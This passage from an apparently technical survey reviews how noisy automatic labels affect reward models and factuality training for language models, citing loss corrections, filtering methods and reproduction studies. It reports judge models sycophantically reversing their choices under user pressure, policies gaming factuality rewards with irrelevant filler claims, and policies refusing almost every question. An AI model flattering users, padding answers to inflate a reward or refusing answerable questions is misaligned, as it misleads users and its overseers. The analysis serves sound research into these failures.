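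Flattery affects labels because models have learned to agree with the people they talk to. Wu asked language models to choose between two responses, then told them that the other response was much better and that they should reconsider. Across 13 models, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. But nine of the 15 models in the wider experiment almost never went along when the user calmly misstated which response they had chosen. A labelling prompt should therefore not reveal which answer anyone prefers, and asking a model to reconsider its choice is not a neutral check. Flattery inside the responses can matter too. The rule that preferred a more positive tone did better than chance on all four datasets.

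A judge can mistake jargon for expertise. Chosen responses were harder to read than rejected ones in all four datasets Hauptvogel and colleagues examined, although the difference was not statistically significant for the original UltraFeedback scores. A developer could have a model rewrite both responses in plain language before the judge compares them, provided the rewrites preserve the claims.

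### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

If labels flip at random and the developer knows how often, the loss itself can compensate. Write L(w, l) for the usual loss on a pair with w as the chosen response and l as the rejected one, and L(l, w) for the loss with the labels reversed. The corrected loss is

[(1 − ε) L(w, l) − ε L(l, w)] / (1 − 2ε).

This works because the corrected loss equals, on average, the loss on clean labels. Suppose w is the better response, and the label is right with probability 1 − ε and reversed with probability ε. Averaged over both cases, the L(l, w) terms cancel, and the coefficients of L(w, l) add up to [(1 − ε)² − ε²] / (1 − 2ε) = 1. Robust DPO (2024) applies this correction to the DPO loss.

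With the Bradley-Terry loss, the formula simplifies. L(w, l) − L(l, w) is just −d, where d is the score gap r(w) − r(l), so the corrected loss is

L(w, l) − d × ε / (1 − 2ε).

At ε = 0.2, a correctly ranked pair with a gap of 2 points has an ordinary loss of 0.13 and a corrected loss of −0.54. The added term restores the gap that the noise would have removed, but it also makes the loss fall without limit as the gap widens. A reward model flexible enough to memorise individual labels can therefore keep lowering its loss by assigning extreme scores, including to pairs whose labels are wrong.

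The correction assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong. With the strict judge from the earlier example, a single error rate of 6% would add a small push towards whichever answer the label favours, which is usually the wrong one for pairs like A and D.

### Filtering by agreement

A developer can look for labels that conflict with other models' scores, instead of correcting every label by the same amount. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, trained ten reward models on the Anthropic pairs, shuffling the pairs differently for each model. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score and averaged the result across the models. The average was negative for about 25% of the pairs, meaning that the models scored the rejected response higher on average.

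To check whether these pairs were mislabelled, the team compared the original labels on separate validation pairs with GPT-4's labels. The two matched on 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest average gaps, 54.4% of pairs with averages near zero, and 95.6% of pairs with the highest averages. A reward model trained only on the fifth of training pairs with the lowest average gaps did worse than chance.

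The simplest repair is to drop the suspicious pairs or reverse their labels. Wang and colleagues also apply σ to the average gap to get a soft label, which is near 0.5 when the average is near zero. In one pair, the chosen answer to a question about studying for a test was "That's a tough one", and the rejected answer was a useful set of tips. The average gap was −5.86, which gives a soft label of 0.003 and in effect reverses the original label.

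This repair assumes that the models have learned the correct pattern and that wrong labels are exceptions to it, so it fails when the labels are consistently wrong in the same way. If a judge usually penalises true elaborations, ten reward models trained on its labels would all learn to do the same, and the filter would then reverse the few labels that were correct. Agreement is better evidence that a label is correct when the labellers fail for different reasons, like the continuations and the judge that the Qwen team combined for mathematics.

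### Leaving the least consistent labels unmatched

*SelectiveRM* compares each label with those of similar outputs. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, base the method on a mathematical technique for finding the cheapest way to match two collections. Here, one collection contains the outputs with their given labels, and the other contains the outputs with the reward model's current predictions. These are yes/no labels for single outputs, not preference pairs. Matching a labelled output i to a prediction for output j costs

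distance between the two texts + loss between label i and prediction j.

A fixed language model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the distance between two texts is the distance between their lists. Suppose an answer has the label "bad", but the reward model gives similar answers a 0.9 probability of being good. Matching it to one of them adds a disagreement penalty of −log(0.1) = 2.3, compared with 0.1 if the label were "good". Matching it to an answer with a low score would reduce the disagreement penalty but increase the distance penalty.

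Ordinary optimal transport must match all the data, so the reward model eventually has to fit the wrong labels too. *SelectiveRM* matches only a set share, such as 80%, and leaves the cases that match worst out of that training step. The best share is roughly one minus the noise rate, so the developer must still estimate how many labels are wrong.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on correct labels agreeing with their neighbours more than wrong ones do, and that noise which imitates a systematic pattern could defeat it. A biased judge produces this kind of noise. If it marks nearly every true elaboration as bad, those wrong labels agree with one another, and the correct exceptions are the hardest to match.

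### What a few clean labels add

*CleanRM*, from a team with the same lead author, uses a small set of trusted labels to estimate how often the judge is wrong about each kind of output. A small network predicts two error rates for every output: μ, the chance that the judge marks it as bad if it is good, and ν, the chance that the judge marks it as good if it is bad. Given a label r of 1 for good or 0 for bad, the method estimates the true label as

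(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν).

Suppose that, among answers that add details to the source text, the judge rejects 60% of the good ones (μ = 0.6) and accepts 10% of the bad ones (ν = 0.1). A label of 1 becomes 3, and a label of 0 becomes −0.33. These values average to the correct labels, with 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 0.33 = 1 for good answers and 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 0.33 = 0 for bad ones.

The network learns the two rates by adjusting them until the corrected labels, paired with their texts, match the trusted set as closely as possible, as measured by optimal transport. A second network, the reward model, then trains with a version of the corrected loss that uses separate μ and ν for each output instead of one ε for all.

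Pan and colleagues tested the method on three datasets by keeping 5% of the training labels clean and flipping some of the rest, with a flip probability that varied by output. The table shows R² on clean test labels. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average.

| Method | Main assumption | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
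| No correction | The labels are right | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Corrected loss with one flip rate | All labels are equally likely to be wrong | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| *SelectiveRM* | Right labels agree with those of similar outputs | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| *CleanRM* | The clean labels cover the same kinds of output | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Estimating a separate rate for each output accounts for most of the gain over the simple correction. The advantage over *SelectiveRM* is smaller, and *SelectiveRM* was trained without clean labels. The policies also improved. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B scored 0.665 on a safety benchmark with the uncorrected reward model and 0.794 with *CleanRM*.

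The test conditions suited the method because the clean labels came from the same datasets as the noisy ones, and the errors followed a pattern that a similar network could learn. A reward model's predictions determined which labels were likely to flip. The labels covered helpfulness, overall quality and safety, and the team left preference pairs for future work. To correct hallucination labels, a developer would need trusted examples of each kind of output that the judge gets wrong, including true additions.

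Even perfect estimates of μ and ν can't restore information the labels never contained. The correction requires μ + ν < 1, which means the judge must accept good outputs more often than bad ones of the same kind. A judge given only the source text may reject every added detail, true or false, in which case μ = 1, ν = 0, and the formula divides by zero.

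## Whether training on automatic labels reduces hallucination

The final test of automatic labels is whether a policy trained on them hallucinates less. Most studies that run this test leave out the reward model. They use the automatic score directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, or rank outputs by it and train the policy with DPO. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about a reward model trained on the labels, since that model would add its own errors. The exceptions include the probes in *Features as Rewards* and the caption reward model trained on the policy's own verified errors, both of which reduced hallucination somewhat.

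### Rewarding only answers without a detected error

The most favourable results come from Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. Their method, Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward), gives each answer a single mark:

1. Before training, the team searches the web for each prompt and stores up to ten pages.
2. The policy writes eight answers to the prompt.
3. For each answer, the system retrieves the eight most relevant passages from the stored pages.
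4. Qwen3-32B compares the answer with the passages. The reward is 0 if it finds a contradiction and 1 otherwise.

The training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the mean reward for the same prompt from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two of the eight answers pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each passing answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. If all eight fail, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

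The team uses an all-or-nothing reward mainly because a policy can exploit partial credit. With a continuous score, the policy can gain a little by changing its style or adding safe statements, even if the errors remain. Checking the whole answer at once also makes training two to four times faster than checking each claim.

The reward doesn't penalize claims for lacking support, so answer D about the bridge passes even if no page mentions the steel span. The vague answer C and "I don't know" also pass. Answer B fails only if a stored page contradicts its claim about the tram line, and few pages list the kinds of traffic a bridge doesn't carry.

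The policy nevertheless made far fewer unsupported claims. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. The long-form rate is the share of incorrect claims in answers about people and other subjects, and the short-form rate is the share of questions answered incorrectly. The last two columns show the win rate on AlpacaEval, which tests open-ended answers, and the average over ten tests of other skills, including AlpacaEval.

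| Training | Long-form hallucination | Short-form hallucination | AlpacaEval | Ten skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% | 61.6 |
| DPO on pairs ranked by VeriScore | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0% | 61.2 |
| Reward from a judge of overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% | 60.6 |
| Reward from VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% | 59.6 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% | 62.2 |

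On long answers, Binary RAR reduced hallucination only slightly more than the continuous VeriScore reward. Its larger advantage was preserving answer quality, whereas the policy trained with VeriScore shifted towards general, trivially true statements. Training on scores from a judge of overall quality made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 10.

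The evaluation used different models from the one that supplied the reward, and it checked for support instead of contradictions, so the policy can't have improved just by satisfying one judge. The scores on tests of other skills are less independent, because the team stopped training if any of them fell by more than 10%.

On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained policy declined to answer 55.2% of questions. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% of questions to 26.8%, while correct ones fell from about 20% to 18%. When the policy had to answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training. It had therefore learned when to decline, without gaining or losing much knowledge.

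The penalty for drifting from the starting model limits this behavior. When the team made the penalty too weak in one experiment, the policy wrote short, uninformative answers. A yes/no reward isn't enough by itself either, because turning VeriScore into one with a threshold of 0.5 still lowered the quality of open-ended answers.

### FactGRPO and the relevance of true claims

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, report that a continuous reward can work if it also measures relevance. Amatya and colleagues call this method FactGRPO. With S supported claims out of T, its reward is

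S / (1 + T) + λ log(1 + S) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the untrained model's, otherwise 0).

The 1 in the first denominator avoids division by zero when an answer contains no claims. The second term rewards detail and the third rewards relevance and overall quality. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The team needed the third term because early policies strayed from the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, one policy said he was an immigration attorney and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The table shows each term's effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over six sets of questions. For the win rate, GPT-4o compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's.

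| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The second trained policy has the best precision and more supported claims than the policy trained for relevance, but it has the lowest win rate. The team found that it had added true statements that were barely relevant to the question. The main version of FactGRPO therefore uses only precision and relevance. It raised precision by 23.1 points and supported claims by 23%. DPO reached almost the same precision (67.8%), but its win rate was 37.8%.

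The team used VeriScore both to compute the reward and to produce the published measurements, but with different models checking the claims. No human verified the claims, because the team says that would have cost too much.

### What Amatya and colleagues could reproduce

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of FactGRPO and four other methods:

- FLAME fine-tunes the policy on its own answers to factual questions, to avoid teaching it to state facts it doesn't know. It then applies DPO to pairs ranked by the share of supported claims.
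- FactAlign labels single responses instead of pairs. A response counts as desirable if its F1@100 exceeds the policy's own average, and a second part of the loss uses labels for individual sentences.
- KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct short answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, plus points for format and for facts in the reasoning.
- FAITH samples several answers to estimate whether the policy knows the fact, writes that estimate into the prompt, and rewards answers or refusals accordingly.

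The team first rebuilt each method in its original setting as closely as it could. None reproduced in full.

| Method | Result | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Biography score, lead over standard training | 5.6 points | 2.6 points |
| FLAME | Win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign | Change in F1@100 after retraining | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL | Accuracy of released model on answered questions | 1.9% to 4.6% | 2.0% to 5.7% |
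| FactGRPO | Precision on biographies | 25.9% to 47.1% | 35.8% to 36.9% |
| FAITH | Average gain in precision, without its retrieval stage | 1.2 points | 0.3 points |

FLAME leads even though, in the reproduction, DPO on its factuality pairs slightly lowered the biography score, from 54.6 to 54.2. Ordinary DPO lowered it more, from 53.9 to 51.6. The published scores show the same pattern. The automatic labels therefore reduced the accuracy lost in preference training but did not make the policy more accurate than it was after fine-tuning.

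FactAlign's released model did better than the retrained one. It made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported claims than its base model. The retraining left out the general preference data that the original method mixes in, and FactAlign's own experiment without that data also did not improve the score.

### The common test

The team then used each of the five methods to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested the resulting models on the same questions. The biography questions and the factual instructions in Alpaca-Fact call for long answers, while SimpleQA and TruthfulQA call for short ones.

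| Method | Biographies, supported / all claims | Biographies, precision | Alpaca-Fact, precision | SimpleQA, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 12.0 / 27.6 | 35.1% | 61.8% | 15% |
| FLAME | 10.6 / 23.5 | 33.8% | 62.1% | 12% |
| FactAlign | 11.7 / 27.1 | 34.3% | 59.8% | 16% |
| KnowRL | 11.3 / 29.8 | 28.1% | 58.2% | 15% |
| FactGRPO | 10.1 / 25.4 | 34.2% | 62.4% | 53% |
| FAITH | 0.4 / 0.6 | 37.4% | 10.1% | 95% |

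No method improved significantly on the untrained model, except for two results that appeared only after the team removed irrelevant claims. FAITH's precision on biographies rose because its answers contained almost nothing. FactGRPO's F1@20 on biographies rose from 0.325 to 0.342, but the gain was no longer significant when the team reset K to the new median of 23 claims. FactGRPO also did significantly better than the untrained model when the evidence came from Wikipedia instead of a web search.

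The last column counts wrong answers as a share of all questions. The untrained model declined 81% of SimpleQA questions, while the FactGRPO policy declined 41% and got most of the rest wrong. Its accuracy rose from 3.4% to 5.2%, but its wrong answers more than tripled, which a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed. On TruthfulQA, FactGRPO's accuracy fell from 41.6% to 23.1%, but its wrong answers also fell, from 48% to 40%, because it declined more often.

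Most of these changes come from the supervised fine-tuning that precedes the main training. After fine-tuning alone, FactGRPO already had an accuracy of 23.6% on TruthfulQA. Across all the methods, the main training changed accuracy on short answers by at most 0.7 points and precision on long answers by less than three points.

### Filler, one-word answers and refusals

The rewards help explain the weak results. FactGRPO's first term, S / (1 + T), increases with the number of claims even when precision stays the same. An answer with 10 supported claims out of 12 earns 10 / 13 = 0.77, while one with 20 out of 24 earns 20 / 25 = 0.80, although both have a precision of 83%.

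True but irrelevant statements, which Amatya and colleagues call filler claims, can raise the reward much further. Suppose a policy has learned little about a person and gets two of four claims right, so the reward's term for correct claims is 2 / 5 = 0.40. Adding ten true statements about the person's profession raises that term to 12 / 15 = 0.80, while the relevance term can lower the reward by at most 0.1.

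One FactGRPO policy, trained without the relevance term, did something similar. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, it generated a statement that it had no information about him and an explanation of what garden designers do. This response scored 0.93. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, it generated a description of the Shaolin Temple, which scored 0.84.

It is less certain that training made filler more common. About 36% of the FactGRPO policy's biographies contained filler, at the bottom of the 36% to 46% range for methods that write long answers. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision on biographies by 4 points for FactGRPO and 7 for the untrained model. On Alpaca-Fact, it lowered precision by 15 points for FactGRPO and 13 for the untrained model. A language model judged which claims were irrelevant, and human annotators confirmed only 55% of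 its "irrelevant" labels, so the true amounts are probably smaller.

FAITH led to the opposite behaviour. Its fine-tuning data consists of short reference answers, and after that stage the average biography shrank from 274 words to three. Many of its Alpaca-Fact answers contain no checkable claim, so its average precision depends on how those answers are scored. The average is 10.1% in the table, where they count as zero, and 78.1% if they are left out.

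The main risk with KnowRL is that the policy learns to refuse too many questions. The reward is 2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal. If the policy has a probability p of being right, answering has an expected reward of 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, so refusing is better whenever p is below two thirds. In several of the team's training runs, the policy ended up refusing at least 97% of questions. It refused only 0.2% when the team used both the published learning rate and the initial fine-tuning stage.

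KnowRL's released model also refuses most of the time. On 500 SimpleQA questions, refusals rose from 10% to 93%, correct answers fell from nine to two, and wrong answers fell from about 440 to 33. The published accuracy goes up because it leaves out refusals, so the increase doesn't show that the model knows more. The model does hallucinate much less, and refusing is reasonable on questions it would almost always get wrong.

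### How much the reproduction can show

The common test used far less training than some of the original studies. FactGRPO ran for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published training, and the team trained small adapters (sets of added weights) instead of the whole model. Its average reward rose only from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80. If training barely raises the reward, the results can't show whether a policy that succeeds in maximizing it becomes more accurate or produces more filler.

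Amatya and colleagues acknowledge that their FactGRPO run tests the smaller budget, not the method itself. They trained each method only once, so they can't say how much the results vary between runs, and they had to replace components that the original teams hadn't released. For FLAME, the fine-tuning answers came from Llama-2-70B instead of the policy, which removes part of the method's rationale.

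*Only Say What You Know*, an independent study from May 2026, also found smaller gains than the original papers. It trained five models with Binary RAR and with the VeriScore reward, and compared both with its own method. The table shows averages over five sets of questions. Recall is again the number of supported claims as a share of K, capped at 100%.

| Training | Qwen3-8B, precision | Qwen3-8B, recall | Llama-3.1-8B, precision | Llama-3.1-8B, recall |
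|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 79.4% | 62.9% | 67.7% |
| VeriScore reward | 60.3% | 78.0% | 63.0% | 80.6% |
| Binary RAR | 62.7% | 76.2% | 62.6% | 81.0% |
| Reliability labels for reasoning steps | 70.8% | 73.1% | 70.4% | 79.0% |

Both rewards left Llama's precision almost unchanged while raising its recall. Its answers contained more true claims, and probably more false ones too.

The last row is the study's own method, which also relies on automatic labels. VeriScore checks the claims in each step of the policy's reasoning, and each step is marked reliable or unreliable based on the share of its claims that are supported. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer using only facts from reliable steps. In a sample of 1,000 answers, this rewriting raised VeriScore precision from 67.8% to 79.8%. Supervised fine-tuning trains the policy to write the reasoning, the marks and the shortened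 answer, so it learns what to leave out from examples rather than from a reward. Answers from the three Qwen models tested became about 60% shorter.

### Avoiding errors by saying less

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) from Peking University and Xiaomi measured how much correct information such training can remove. Their reward for long answers resembles Binary RAR but is stricter, because an answer earns 1 only if a judge finds support for every claim. They also left out the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

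The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. FACTS Grounding asks questions about a supplied document, while the other two test what the model knows.

| Test | Claims per answer | Correct claims, share | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore biographies | 16.6 to 8.0 | 28.7% to 75.7% | 4.8 to 6.1 |
| LongFact | 22.6 to 14.7 | 89.9% to 97.3% | 20.3 to 14.3 |
| FACTS Grounding | 8.5 to 4.2 | 83.6% to 93.1% | 7.1 to 3.9 |

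On biographies, where most of the original claims were false, the policy made half as many claims, but a larger number of them were correct. It also refused about 30% of the questions. On the other two tests, the original answers were mostly right, and the policy removed far more true claims than false ones. On FACTS Grounding, the average answer lost 3.2 correct claims and 1.1 incorrect ones.

These losses occurred even though the reward already included a penalty for thin answers. A judge rated each answer's information density, and the policy lost up to 0.2 points if it answered the question without adding any detail. The team tried two other remedies:

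- Giving a point when a judge found the answer more informative than the untrained model's hardly increased the number of claims. The team suspects that the judge kept preferring the shorter answers because the untrained model's long ones contained so many errors.
- Rewarding the number of claims as a share of the untrained model's did make answers longer, but it gave the lowest accuracy on all three tests.

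The team concludes that developers must choose between accuracy and detail for each application. Coverage rubrics are a more precise remedy than counting claims. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead guards against padding by adding a length penalty and a separate preference reward model's score to its factual reward.

How often the policy declines short questions depends on the reward for declining. The Peking University and Xiaomi team gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0.1 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, so the policy should attempt any question it has more than a 10% chance of getting right. KnowRL sets that threshold at 67%. Under Binary RAR, declining always earns the full point, so an attempt can never earn more, and only the drift penalty keeps the policy answering.

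The policy's tendency to refuse didn't carry over to prompts without an instruction to do so. When half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" and the test prompts did not, the policy recognised none of the unanswerable questions.

### Reconciling the results

The studies conflict most directly over Binary RAR, because two teams applied it to Qwen3-8B and tested the model on biographies. Chen, Asai and colleagues report that the share of unsupported claims fell from 76.2% to 45.8%. *Only Say What You Know* reports a slight rise, from 69.3% to 70.4%. The teams used different training prompts and evaluation judges, and the second team ran Binary RAR as a baseline against its own method, so it had less reason to tune it carefully.

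In the original study, the policy cut its claims per biography by more than half. In the rerun, recall on biographies rose by a point, so the policy probably hadn't learned to leave out uncertain claims. Counting true and false claims separately, with unsupported claims counted as false, shows this difference in the other studies too.

| Policy and test | True claims per answer | False claims per answer |
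|---|---|---|
| Binary RAR, original study, biographies | 8.8 to 8.6 | 21.2 to 5.0 |
| FactGRPO, original study, six tests | 23.5 to 29.0 | 22.1 to 10.8 |
| FactGRPO, common test, biographies | 12.0 to 10.1 | 15.6 to 15.3 |
| FAITH, common test, biographies | 12.0 to 0.4 | 15.6 to 0.2 |
| Reward for fully supported answers, LongFact | 20.3 to 14.3 | 2.3 to 0.4 |

Only the first two rows show results a developer would want, and both come from the teams that designed the methods. The FactGRPO reproduction removed more true claims than false ones, but it had too little training to refute the original result. FAITH's policy has the fewest false claims but is useless for writing biographies.

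The favourable results probably aren't just artefacts of automatic scoring. Human checkers confirmed that FactTune's biographies had become more accurate, and Binary RAR and the Peking University and Xiaomi study both tested long answers about general knowledge with different judges from those used in training. How reliably another team can obtain the same gains remains doubtful.

Automatic labels can reduce hallucination, mostly by training a policy to leave out doubtful claims. They help most when the policy initially makes many false claims and can distinguish the doubtful ones. When nearly all of its claims are already true, most of the claims it learns to leave out under the same reward are correct.
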